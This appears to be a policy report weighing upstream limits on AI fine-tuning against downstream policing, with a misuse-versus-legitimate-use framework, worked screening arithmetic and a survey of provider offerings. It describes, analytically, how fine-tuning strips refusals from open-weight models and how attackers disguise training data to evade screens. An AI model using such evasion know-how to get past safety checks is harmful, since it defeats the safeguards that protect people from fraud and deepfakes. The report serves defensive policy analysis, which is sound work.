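# Limiting AI Customization or Policing What Users Build: Effectiveness, Evasion and Costs

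## How AI models are customized and where a provider can step in

AI customization means changing how an existing AI model behaves, either by training it further or by attaching instructions and files to it. A law firm might customize a model to pull clauses out of contracts, and an illustrator might customize one to draw in a particular style. Other people want a model that will help with fraud or produce sexual images of a real person. Companies that let people adapt AI models can try to prevent such harm by limiting in advance which models, training methods, data and tasks they allow, or by watching what people build and acting against violations. Either approach also gets in the way of people with legitimate projects, so judging it means weighing the misuse it prevents against the legitimate use it hinders.

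### What customization changes

A stored AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a government-backed expert review, defines weights as the parameters that determine how a model generates its outputs. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. A developer sets the weights by training the model. Software runs huge amounts of text or images through it, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The resulting behavior isn't written down as rules, so nobody can remove a behavior by deleting a line.

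Large developers usually add safety training, a further round of training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for malware. Refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of the model's behavior, so anyone who can change the weights can change the refusals too. Many providers also use filters, separate programs that check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. Filters only help while the model runs on a machine the provider controls.

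Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the most common form, the customer supplies prompts together with the answers the model should give. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. The customer uploads a file of examples, picks a base model and starts a job. OpenAI's system then updates the weights, which can take minutes or hours, and returns a model ID that the customer includes in later requests to use the customized model. The sample data in Microsoft's equivalent guide consists of trivia questions with correct but sarcastic answers. With enough of these examples, the model also answers new questions sarcastically. In a variant called direct preference optimization, *Model optimization* by OpenAI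 explains, the model is given a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and trained toward the better one.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or another AI model that scores each answer, rather than fixed answers for the model to copy. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the model produces several answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In OpenAI's example, a model learns to fill in questionnaires about a company's security. One grader checks whether the model chose the right label (yes, no or needs review), a second rates the written explanation from 0 to 1, and the average of the two is the reward. This is harder for a provider to inspect for misuse than a file of questions and answers, because part of what the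 customer is training for is defined by the grader.

Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning differ in the signal the model learns from. People can combine either with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which changes how many numbers are trained. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids called matrices. Full fine-tuning may adjust every entry in a matrix *W*. LoRA freezes *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added as a correction, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With *B* at 4,096 by 8 and *A* at 8 by 4,096, the correction needs only 65,536, or 256 times fewer. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports that it can fine-tune GPT-3 with 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the memory. Microsoft uses LoRA in its hosted service. The method matters at least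 as much outside such services, because it makes fine-tuning possible on a home computer and produces a small add-on file that people can share separately from the original model.

Building a custom chatbot is the lightest form of customization and doesn't change the model's weights. The builder writes standing instructions, called a system message, which the provider's software places before every conversation. The builder can also attach files. When a user asks a question, the software finds relevant passages in those files and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A chatbot told to be rude will often be rude, so Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) overstates the case when it claims that prompting and retrieval "do not change model behavior." But the model's safety training stays in place, and someone who wants harmful output has to get past it in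 conversation.

### What a provider can see and undo

How much a provider can do about a customized model depends less on the form of customization than on whose computers do the work.

A hosted fine-tuning service runs entirely on the provider's computers. On Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building with AI models, customers can upload data and train, deploy and delete their models. They do this through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from the university's institute for human-centered AI, points out that customers can update a model this way without directly touching its parameters. The provider can therefore read the training data, test the resulting model, log how people use it and switch it off. It may choose to keep less of this information than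 it could. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* states that the company's safety checks do not store the training data and record only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. The same applies to custom chatbots that run on the provider's machines, except that customers supply instructions and files instead of training data.

Providers can stop offering hosted fine-tuning. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. Starting January 6, 2027, its remaining active customers will no longer be able to create new jobs, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Models they have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

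An open-weight release gives up nearly all of this control. The developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them on their own hardware. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with two language models called gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI would have no way to add protections or revoke access. Open-weight models can have refusals just as closed ones do, but these are much easier to remove, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though many users will lack the skill or incentive to do so. The developer has to make any changes to the model itself before publication. A company that later runs an open-weight model as a service can control how its own customers use it, but anyone it turns away can still download the weights.

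Hosting sites, where people publish and download models, are a third setting. Many of the models are made by other users. Hugging Face carries models for all sorts of tasks, and had more than 1.2 million when Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt surveyed it for *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). Civitai is popular with people who make image models. A hosting site usually had no part in the training and never saw the data, but it does see the uploaded file, the model's name and description, the uploader's account and the number of downloads. These details can indicate what a model is for. Civitai's searchable tags, for example, included "Celebrity". *Deepfakes on Demand* found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes (realistic synthetic images of identifiable people), most of them on Civitai. A site can take a model down within minutes, but it can't remove the copies that people have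 already downloaded. Hugging Face can also run models for users, as OpenAI mentions in its download instructions for gpt-oss, so the boundary between hosting sites and hosted services is not sharp.

### The control points in order

From the decision to offer customization to the removal of a finished model, there are six points at which a company might intervene:

1. The models and methods on offer. A provider can decline to let customers fine-tune its strongest model, or can withhold a training method. In May 2026, for example, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, as generally available for that method and the stronger GPT-5 as open only in a private preview.

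2. The training data. The provider can scan an uploaded file before training starts and reject it. Microsoft's scan covers violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm.

3. The finished model. Between training and deployment the provider can test what came out. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the new model and blocks deployment if the rate of harmful answers is too high.

4. Use. Once the model is running, the provider can monitor requests and answers, and block some of them.

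5. The account. The provider can warn, suspend or ban the customer behind a model.

6. Published copies. A hosting site can remove a model that someone has shared, and a provider can unpublish a custom chatbot.

Points 1 to 3 are upstream limits, because they apply before anyone uses the customized model. Points 4 to 6 are downstream enforcement. Accounts fall partly into both categories. VentureBeat reported that when OpenAI launched reinforcement fine-tuning, it offered the method to verified organizations. Checking an organization's identity before giving it access is an upstream limit, even though the check concerns the account.

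Few companies have all six points available to them.

| Control point | Hosted fine-tuning service | Developer of an open-weight model | Hosting site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and methods | Can withhold either | One decision, whether to release | Can refuse types of upload |
| Training data | Can scan it | Never sees users' data | Rarely sees it |
| Finished model | Can test before deployment | Can test only its own release | Can inspect the file and its description |
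| Use | Can monitor and block | No view of private use | Only if the site runs the model |
| Account | Can suspend or ban | Usually no account to act on | Can ban the uploader |
| Published copies | Can unpublish chatbots; keeps the weights | Cannot recall them | Can remove the listing, not downloaded copies |

Data screening happens upstream, before the customized model exists, but it is still a way of policing users, so the upstream/downstream distinction doesn't match the one between limiting customization and policing users. When OpenAI's system rejects a training file, the error message, which one customer copied into the forum post *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, gives as a possible reason that the file contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies." That is a finding, made by software, that a particular customer broke the rules. Keeping GPT-5 out of general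 fine-tuning requires no such finding, because the restriction applies whatever customers upload. Data screening therefore shares the weaknesses of policing. It can flag customers who broke no rules, determined customers can try to get around it, and people blocked by mistake need somewhere to appeal. Withholding a model or a method from everyone largely avoids those problems, but it also turns away customers who would have done nothing wrong.

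### Two cases

Two examples will recur in later sections, because they put opposite kinds of strain on these controls.

In the first, a company wants to train a content-moderation classifier, a model that sorts posts into those a platform should remove and those it should keep. To learn to recognize violent threats, the model needs correctly labeled examples of them in its training data. This is a mainstream use of the technology. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* includes enforcing content moderation policies, and OpenAI has showcased SafetyKit, which uses reinforcement fine-tuning to help detect scams and illegal products. Yet to a scanner for violent content, the company's file looks like an attempt to train a violent model.

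This has happened to real customers. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a question on Microsoft's support forum, describes a fine-tuning job that failed because the data contained violence. Ayala wrote that the flagged examples were essential to a classifier, so deleting them was no solution. Ayala's organization already had Microsoft's approval to change the content filters on deployed models, but the check on training data is separate, and customers cannot adjust that check's thresholds. The rejected file in the OpenAI forum post came from an academic training a model to classify political discourse, including crude language. Two forum posts are not enough to show how common such rejections are.

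In the second case, a person collects 20 ordinary photographs of a woman without her consent, perhaps from her social media account, and uses them to train an image model that can depict her in any scene. Hawkins and colleagues report that this can take as few as 20 images and about fifteen minutes on a consumer-grade computer. Each photograph is unobjectionable, showing her at a wedding, on a beach or holding a dog. Microsoft's four categories of harmful content would not catch the set, because none of them concerns consent, and the pictures would look the same if she had agreed to the project or were training the model herself. The person could also train an open-weight image model at home, without any company seeing the photographs. The first company with a realistic chance of noticing would then be the hosting site where they post the result, if they post it at all.

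## How to weigh misuse prevented against legitimate use lost

A screen that rejects the moderation company's file and passes the 20 photographs makes two different errors, and it isn't obvious how to add them up. Anderljung and Hazell propose a framework for doing so in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a post for the research organization GovAI. Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025) later published a journal version, *Protecting society from AI misuse*.

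### The chain from capability to response

The framework treats misuse as a chain of events in which someone gains a capability, uses it, causes harm, and then may or may not face consequences. Companies and governments can step in anywhere along the chain. With pornographic deepfakes, for example, a developer can block its image generator from producing sexual images, or keep the weights private so that nobody can remove the block. Anderljung and Hazell call these capabilities interventions. A social network can find the images and stop people from sharing them, which is harm mitigation. Harm response comes last, when the offender loses access or faces prosecution and the victim gets some remedy.

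Most of what a customization provider can do belongs to the capability stage. Withholding a training method, rejecting a file and filtering answers all limit what a person can get out of a model, although filtering acts later, on the model's output. Some controls belong to more than one stage. Banning a customer punishes them and cuts off the capability. A hosting site that deletes a deepfake model takes the capability away from everyone who hasn't yet downloaded it, perhaps long after the model was first used to harm the woman it depicts.

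Anderljung and Hazell argue that controls tend to get blunter the earlier they apply in a model's development and use, because whoever applies them has less context. Someone who asks how to break into a network may be a criminal or a professional hired to test it. A developer deciding what a model should be able to do can't tell which of them will ask. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* makes a similar point about coding ability, which is useful for both ordinary work and cyberattacks. A rule against all text about violence would block novels as well as some threats. Whoever applies controls later has more evidence, such as what the output says and what the person did with it.

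The two recurring cases fit this argument fairly well. A scanner finds violent posts in the moderation company's file, but a test of the finished model could show that it only sorts posts into "remove" and "keep." The photographs of the woman show no sign of misuse, but a public listing that names her and advertises explicit images of her does. However, she may already have been harmed by the time that listing appears. Some early controls block nobody. An invisible watermark, for example, is built into a model's images before anyone misuses them and helps social networks find the images later.

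Anderljung and Hazell prefer mitigation and response where those are enough. They think restricting a capability is most warranted when some or all of these conditions hold:

- The harm from misuse is especially large. If it greatly outweighs the benefit from use, even a blunt restriction can be worth its cost.
- Other controls do too little by themselves.
- Someone can restrict the capability in a targeted way, with little effect on legitimate users.

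Whether other controls are available matters most for open-weight models. A developer can't recall published weights, so preventing misuse depends more on limits set before release. This strengthens the case for an early limit, but such a limit still restricts legitimate use along with misuse.

### The formulas

To compare harm prevented with use lost, the framework multiplies two ratios:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

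Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on misuses caught ÷ average effect on uses caught)

The Value Ratio compares the harm from misuse with the value of legitimate use before any control is added. When it is above 1, the harm exceeds the value, and withdrawing the service would be a net gain. Both harm and value include side effects on other people. For example, if academics lose access to a model, society also loses some of its ability to find the model's flaws.

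The Targetedness Ratio describes the control. Its first factor compares how often the control catches misuse with how often it catches legitimate use by mistake. The second accounts for how much catching something changes the outcome. If a fraudster gets the same help elsewhere that afternoon, the control prevents almost no harm. If a company wins an appeal after a week, it loses a week but can still continue its project.

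The framework's verbal definition of the Targetedness Ratio divides the percentage of use value lost by the percentage reduction in harm, while its equation does the reverse. The equation's version is the one to use. With it, a higher number means a better-targeted control, and the product, which combines the numbers of misuses and uses with the percentages and the averages, equals total harm prevented divided by total legitimate value lost. If the product is above 1, the control prevents more harm than the legitimate value lost. The cost of running the control, and the privacy customers give up when a provider reads their data, still have to be counted separately.

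The averages are the weak part of this comparison because no one has a common unit for the harm of a deepfake and the value of a content classifier. Analysts can make some progress without one by calculating how many times larger the average harm from misuse would have to be than the average value of legitimate use for the control to break even.

Mills (2024), in *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, argues that only two reasons justify guardrails: preventing accidental misuse, and preventing people, by proportionate means, from violating other people's rights. Mills accepts, as a consequence of liberty, that developers will release technologies that people can and will misuse. On this view, a control isn't justified just because the misuse it prevents outweighs the legitimate use lost. A control on sexual deepfakes of a woman who never consented would presumably still be justified, because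 they violate her rights, but a ban on gruesome fiction probably wouldn't be.

### A worked example

Suppose customers submit 10,000 training jobs to a hosted service and 50 of them are malicious. The provider's screen catches 90% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,950 legitimate ones. It stops 45 malicious jobs, misses 5 and rejects 199 legitimate ones. About 18% of its flags (45 of 244) are correct.

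More than four out of five of the screen's flags are therefore wrong, even though it catches 90% of malicious jobs and passes 98% of legitimate ones. This base-rate problem arises because legitimate jobs outnumber malicious ones by 199 to 1, so a 2% error rate among legitimate jobs produces more flags than a 90% detection rate among malicious ones. If 1,000 of the 10,000 jobs were malicious, the same screen would stop 900 of them and wrongly reject 180 legitimate jobs, and 83% of its flags would be correct.

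If half the attackers disguise their data so that the screen catches only 5% of their jobs, it will catch an average of 1.25 of the 25 disguised jobs. It will still catch 90% of the other 25, or 22.5 on average.

| | No disguise | Half the attackers disguise their data |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious jobs stopped | 45 | 23.75 |
| Malicious jobs missed | 5 | 26.25 |
| Legitimate jobs rejected | 199 | 199 |
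| Share of flags that are correct | 18% | 11% |
| Harm per malicious job needed to break even, in multiples of the value of a legitimate job | 4.4 | 8.4 |

Legitimate customers lose as much as before, but get about half the protection. Each break-even figure is the number of legitimate jobs rejected divided by the number of malicious jobs stopped, assuming that a block removes all of a job's harm or value. A figure of 8.4 means that blocking is worthwhile only if the average malicious job does more than 8.4 times as much harm as the average legitimate job does good. Help with a serious crime could easily do that much harm, but crude jokes probably wouldn't.

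The share of malicious jobs stopped can also overstate the harm prevented, because the attackers who get through by disguising their data may well be the more dangerous ones. If each disguised job would do ten times the harm of an undisguised one, the screen still stops almost half of the malicious jobs but prevents only about 13% of the harm.

The same arithmetic applies to real test results. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse, using 2,332 invented messages and conversations, about half of them harmful. A software company commissioned the work. In the English set for social engineering (manipulating people into handing over money or access), the service caught 92.5% of harmful cases and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. About 96% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of real messages were harmful, the share of correct flags could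 be as low as 8%, allowing cautiously for sampling error. In three other categories the service flagged no harmless English cases, but each set had little more than a hundred of them. That result is compatible with a true rate of 3%, which would leave only about a fifth of flags correct if 1% of messages were harmful.

The service flagged none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages, but it flagged 10 of the 171 harmless ones that Tuzhykov had made by minimally editing a harmful message. These were messages, not training files, so the percentages don't carry over to fine-tuning services, but the pattern of mistakes is probably relevant. A provider's overall error rate can similarly look small even when the errors are concentrated among customers whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as the moderation company.

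### Evasion, false rejection and displacement

Three measures supply most of the evidence that the formulas need.

The evasion rate is the share of prohibited attempts that pass a control. In the example, it rises from 10% to 52.5% when half the attackers start disguising their data. Calculating it requires a clear count of prohibited attempts. The rate applies to only one control at a time, since a job that evades the data screen may still fail the test of the finished model.

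A false rejection is a legitimate dataset, model or user that a control blocks by mistake. The false rejection rate is the share of legitimate cases blocked this way. In the example it is 2%, while 82% of flags are wrong. A provider could truthfully publish either number, but they would give very different impressions. The false rejection rate also excludes customers who never apply because they expect a refusal, and those who are turned away because the provider withholds a method from everyone. The rejected classifier data described earlier would count as false rejections if the projects were legitimate, as the customers maintained.

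Displacement is the movement of a prohibited activity to another provider or site after one blocks it. Suppose 30 of the 45 people stopped by the screen train the same model at home on open weights. The provider has still kept 45 malicious jobs off its service, but only 15 have been prevented overall, so the break-even figure triples from 4.4 to 13.3. The provider also loses sight of the other 30. When a hosting site bans a category of model, as Civitai did with models of real people, it can't tell from its own catalog how many have moved elsewhere. Legitimate customers can move too, which reduces the harm of rejecting them if the alternative is good enough.

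The comparison also depends on how long a restriction works. It may keep a capability from most people for a year, until other developers' models catch up. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer," a limited period in which society can prepare defenses. If that's right, a control can be worth having even if attackers will eventually get around it, but much of its value depends on whether anybody uses the time to prepare.

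### Why laboratory results and ban counts mislead

Much of the published evidence on evasion comes from laboratory attacks, in which researchers try to beat a control and report how often they succeed. In the worked example, a researcher testing the disguise would report a 95% success rate, but the evasion rate in the field would be 52.5% if half the attackers used the disguise and 18.5% if a tenth did. The laboratory figure is correct and shows a serious weakness in the screen, but it does not measure how many people will find that weakness or choose to exploit it.

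CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, separates three questions that are easy to confuse in such results: whether a system can do a harmful thing, how well it does it, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. A laboratory attack can answer the first two.

Tests can overstate or understate how well real attackers will do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might test its protections. It calls for testers who are more skilled than the novices the developer is worried about, and who earn large sums for succeeding. These testers should do better than the average attacker. But once a model is public, far more people look for ways around its protections, and anyone who finds one can share it with people who couldn't have found it themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's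 *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore recommends stating which attackers a protection is meant to stop, and retesting it at regular intervals.

Results also depend on the test material. Tuzhykov generated most of the test cases with two families of AI models. The service caught 93.6% of the harmful cases written by one of them, Anthropic's Claude, but only 19 of 28 written by Alibaba's Qwen, a family held back for comparison. The Qwen sample is tiny, but the gap is a reason to be careful when comparing percentages from different tests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack works better, rest on success rates that aren't comparable.

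Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the time an attacker has to spend. Suppose someone needs *r* answers from a model and can use *Q* a day. Without protections, the work takes *r*/*Q* days. If getting around the protections for all those answers takes *E*(*r*) days, the same chance of success now takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days. With 100 answers at 10 a day and 20 days of evasion, a 10-day project becomes a 30-day one. Anyone who would have given up after two weeks is deterred, even though every protection can eventually be beaten. A plain evasion rate doesn't capture that. They acknowledge that the method suits harms that need sustained help. It is much less reassuring where a few requests are enough, as for the person with the 20 photographs, who needs only one successful training job.

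Companies tend to instead publish counts of what they caught, such as accounts banned or models removed, which leave out the misuse they missed. In the example, the provider makes 244 flags before the attackers change tactics and about 223 after. If it banned every flagged customer, its ban count would fall by 9% while the number of malicious jobs getting through rose fivefold.

Social media companies ran into this problem earlier. Facebook (2021) reported that its systems had found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. It conceded that this figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing." Action counts can also mislead. Meta's *Content actioned* explains that removals can drop sharply after a wave of crude spam ends, even if detection has improved. The company therefore also estimates prevalence, which Meta's *Prevalence*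 defines as the percentage of all views that were of violating content.

A fine-tuning provider could do something similar by having people review a random sample of the jobs that passed its screen. This would be expensive because misuse is rare. In the example without disguise, 9,756 jobs pass and 5 of them are malicious, so reviewing 1,000 would uncover an average of about 0.5 malicious jobs. With disguise, the average would be between two and three, if reviewers could recognize the disguised jobs that the screen missed.

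## Limiting which models and training methods are offered

A provider only has to screen the training jobs it accepts. It can decline to offer fine-tuning for a model, offer it only to approved customers, or offer only some training methods. Declining altogether is the least selective of these limits because it blocks both a company training a content classifier and a person training a fraud assistant.

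### OpenAI's service from launch to closure

OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning in August 2023, starting with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Self-serve fine-tuning lets customers upload data and start a training job without dealing with anyone at the company. By April 2024, thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). OpenAI expected the vast majority of organizations to eventually have customized models.

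In August 2024 OpenAI opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to developers on every paid tier, without asking them to apply. It relied on automated safety tests and on monitoring to prevent misuse, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024).

The job site Indeed is a good example of what customers wanted from the service. It fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain to job seekers why a particular opening suited them. Training taught the model things that Indeed had spelled out in every request, so its prompts needed 80% fewer tokens (the chunks of text by which AI companies bill). Indeed went from sending fewer than a million of these messages a month to about 20 million.

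OpenAI never added its newer models to the list of those customers could fine-tune. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, it still listed only GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions for training on text examples, GPT-4o for training on images, and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Changelog* records no fine-tuning launch between June and early November 2026. Customers who wanted a fine-tuned OpenAI model therefore had to do without the improvements in newer ones.

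By then OpenAI was already closing the service. It announced the closure on May 7, 2026, and OpenAI gives three stages:

- From May 7, 2026, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job could not start one.
- From July 2, organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days could not start new jobs either.
- From January 6, 2027, nobody can.

Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 model for removal on October 23, 2026. Since o4-mini was the only model on the public list for reinforcement fine-tuning, the method effectively ended on that date, more than two months before the official closing date. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and all their fine-tuned versions follow on January 14, 2027, so a model that a customer trains in the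 first days of January will work for little more than a week.

OpenAI announced the January retirements on October 14. This gave customers three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy promises at least six for generally available models (Digital Matters, *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14*, 2026). The policy allows a faster timeline when safety or compliance requires it, but OpenAI gave no reason. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, a small, cheap model, as the replacement. Customers can't fine-tune Luna, so they have no OpenAI model left to retrain on.

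OpenAI emailed developers to explain why it was closing the fine-tuning service, and Sawers (2026) quotes the email in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster," so fewer uses require fine-tuning. The quoted passages don't mention safety. The closure is useful evidence of what happens when a provider withdraws customization, but not that OpenAI considered fine-tuning too dangerous to offer.

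The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. OpenAI chose to limit fine-tuning to models from 2025 or earlier, which was bound to reduce demand. Two users suggested other motives without offering evidence. One guessed in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the company was short of computing power. Another suggested in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* that it wanted to save money.

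### What other companies allow

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own Foundry platform and has not followed OpenAI's schedule. In February 2026, a Microsoft employee announced that current customers could continue training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and wrote that hundreds of customers used fine-tuned versions of them (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Foundry also offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, which was never on OpenAI's public list. At the end of May 2026, Microsoft (2026) moved this from preview to "gated" general availability. Customers must request access, and those Microsoft approves get the same support commitments as for other products. Microsoft's announcement doesn't include the criteria for approval or the share of applicants it turns away.

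Microsoft also limits how customers can fine-tune GPT-5. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists supervised fine-tuning for the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5. Customers therefore can't train GPT-5 by giving it a file of questions and answers to copy. The list also includes four open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

A newer Microsoft offering involves even closer contact with the customer. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes a system that applies reinforcement learning to a company's own data and procedures. In June it was in private preview, and customers could get it only through Microsoft engineers working with them directly. Microsoft presents this as a service to businesses, but it would also make misuse harder to hide, since the engineers presumably learn what the model is for.

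Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has allowed very little fine-tuning, and only through Amazon. In July 2024, customers who wanted to fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, a model from early that year, had to ask their account team or submit a support ticket, according to *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2024) from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon made the service generally available that November. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes Haiku as Anthropic's most compact model and Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. In 2026, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model that customers could fine-tune, according to Shankaran, the founder of a software company called CallSphere.

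Amazon restricts its own models less. In July 2026 AWS listed several models in its Nova and Titan families, including image generators, as open to fine-tuning on Bedrock. On SageMaker, another Amazon platform, customers can fine-tune open-weight models without managing hardware. AWS added 12 of these in March, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Sawers reported that Google still let enterprise customers fine-tune its Gemini models through its Vertex AI platform in May 2026.

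| Company | What customers can fine-tune | Who has access | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, until January 2027 | Only existing, active customers | November 2026 |
| Microsoft | Older OpenAI models, GPT-5 (reinforcement only), four open-weight models | General access for most OpenAI models, approval for GPT-5 | May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | Amazon's customers | July 2026 |
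| Amazon | Its own Nova and Titan models, many open-weight models | Amazon's customers | July 2026 |
| Google | Gemini models, through Vertex AI | Enterprise customers | May 2026 |

These companies' lists restrict models and methods, while usage policies and automated checks on the data and the finished model mostly handle prohibited tasks. But the choice of models can rule out a task by itself. OpenAI let customers train GPT-4o to understand images better, but it never listed an image generator for fine-tuning. Someone with 20 photographs of a woman could not have used the service to train a model to generate images of her, even if the photographs looked innocent. Amazon lets customers fine-tune image generators, so it must rely on other controls to prevent this.

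When OpenAI trains specialist models itself, it restricts who can use them and for what. According to its changelog, GPT-6 Rosalind, a biology model, is available only to organizations OpenAI has approved, for internal research by authorized users. Its models trained to find and exploit security flaws require separate approval, and customers may use them only for testing that the target has explicitly authorized. These models give some professionals what they might otherwise have sought from fine-tuning. Because OpenAI controls the training, customers cannot train away the model's refusals. An approved customer could still lie about their purpose, however, and OpenAI would have to detect this from how they use the model.

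### Tinker and control over the training process

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, takes nearly the opposite approach. It launched Tinker, a service for training open-weight models, in October 2025 and dropped the waitlist that December. At launch, Tinker offered models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. It trains them with LoRA, the add-on method that takes little computing power.

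Customers of OpenAI's service chose among a few ready-made methods and adjusted a few settings. Tinker gives its customers the separate steps of training. One command runs a batch of examples through the model and calculates how each trainable number should change to reduce the error. Another applies those changes. A third has the model generate text, and a fourth saves the model's current state. The customer writes a program that calls these commands in whatever order the project needs and runs it on an ordinary computer. Thinking Machines supplies the expensive hardware that does the calculations.

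With this design, the company can't really withhold a training method, because the same commands can run supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences, reinforcement learning or a newly invented method. The company also learns less about what a customer is trying to achieve. When OpenAI ran reinforcement fine-tuning, it received the customer's grader as part of the job. A Tinker customer can run the grader on their own computer, so Thinking Machines receives the text and a number derived from each score but not the rule behind the scores. Customers can also download the finished add-on, and after that the company can rely on little except its contract terms.

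That is less reckless than it sounds next to Anthropic's caution, because Thinking Machines could not have prevented fine-tuning by refusing to offer it. Nobody outside Anthropic has the weights of its models, so if it declines to offer fine-tuning, nobody else can fine-tune them. The models on Tinker were already public, so anyone whom Thinking Machines turned away could rent hardware and train the same model, with more effort and some technical skill, and the company would see none of it.

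### How much misuse a closed service prevents

When a provider stops accepting fine-tuning jobs, the evasion rate for this control falls to zero because attackers can no longer submit disguised training files. However, people can still misuse the base model through prompts, and customers can keep using their existing customized models until the provider retires the base models.

Requiring approval is a weaker limit. Microsoft's requirement for GPT-5 might keep out casual offenders, who would have to give a plausible account of themselves, but it can't stop an employee of an approved company from misusing the access. Microsoft's software lets companies allow some staff to train a model but only those with a higher role to deploy it. This may catch a rogue employee, but it won't help if the whole organization is involved. No one has published evasion rates for this kind of approval requirement.

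In Anderljung and Hazell's framework, a complete withdrawal blocks 100% of misuses and 100% of legitimate uses. The first factor in the Targetedness Ratio is therefore 1, meaning that the control doesn't distinguish between the two. Whether the withdrawal is worthwhile then depends on how much misuse there was before it, and on how easily misusers and legitimate users can each get the same thing some other way.

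In the earlier example, customers submit 10,000 jobs, 50 of them malicious, and half the attackers disguise their data. The provider's screen stops 23.75 malicious jobs and wrongly rejects 199 legitimate ones. Closing the service would also stop the other 26.25 malicious jobs, but it would turn away the other 9,751 legitimate ones. Closing the service is justified over screening alone only if the average malicious job does at least about 371 times as much harm as the average legitimate job does good. If prompting serves four in five of the legitimate customers equally well, the figure drops to 74. If 60% of the attackers stopped only by the closure then train an open-weight model elsewhere, it rises to 186.

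All of these inputs are invented, but they show that the case for closing a service depends mainly on the share of legitimate customers who can do without it and the share of attackers who can't. The second share depends on how much better the withheld model is than the best one anybody can download. Someone who wants a model to write crude scam messages or make sexual deepfakes doesn't need the newest model from a leading company. Someone attempting a difficult cyberattack may well need it, and as long as open-weight models lag behind, a company that withholds fine-tuning of its strongest model denies that person a capability they can't get by downloading a model. Microsoft's approval requirement for GPT-5 is therefore easier to defend than one for GPT-4o mini would be.

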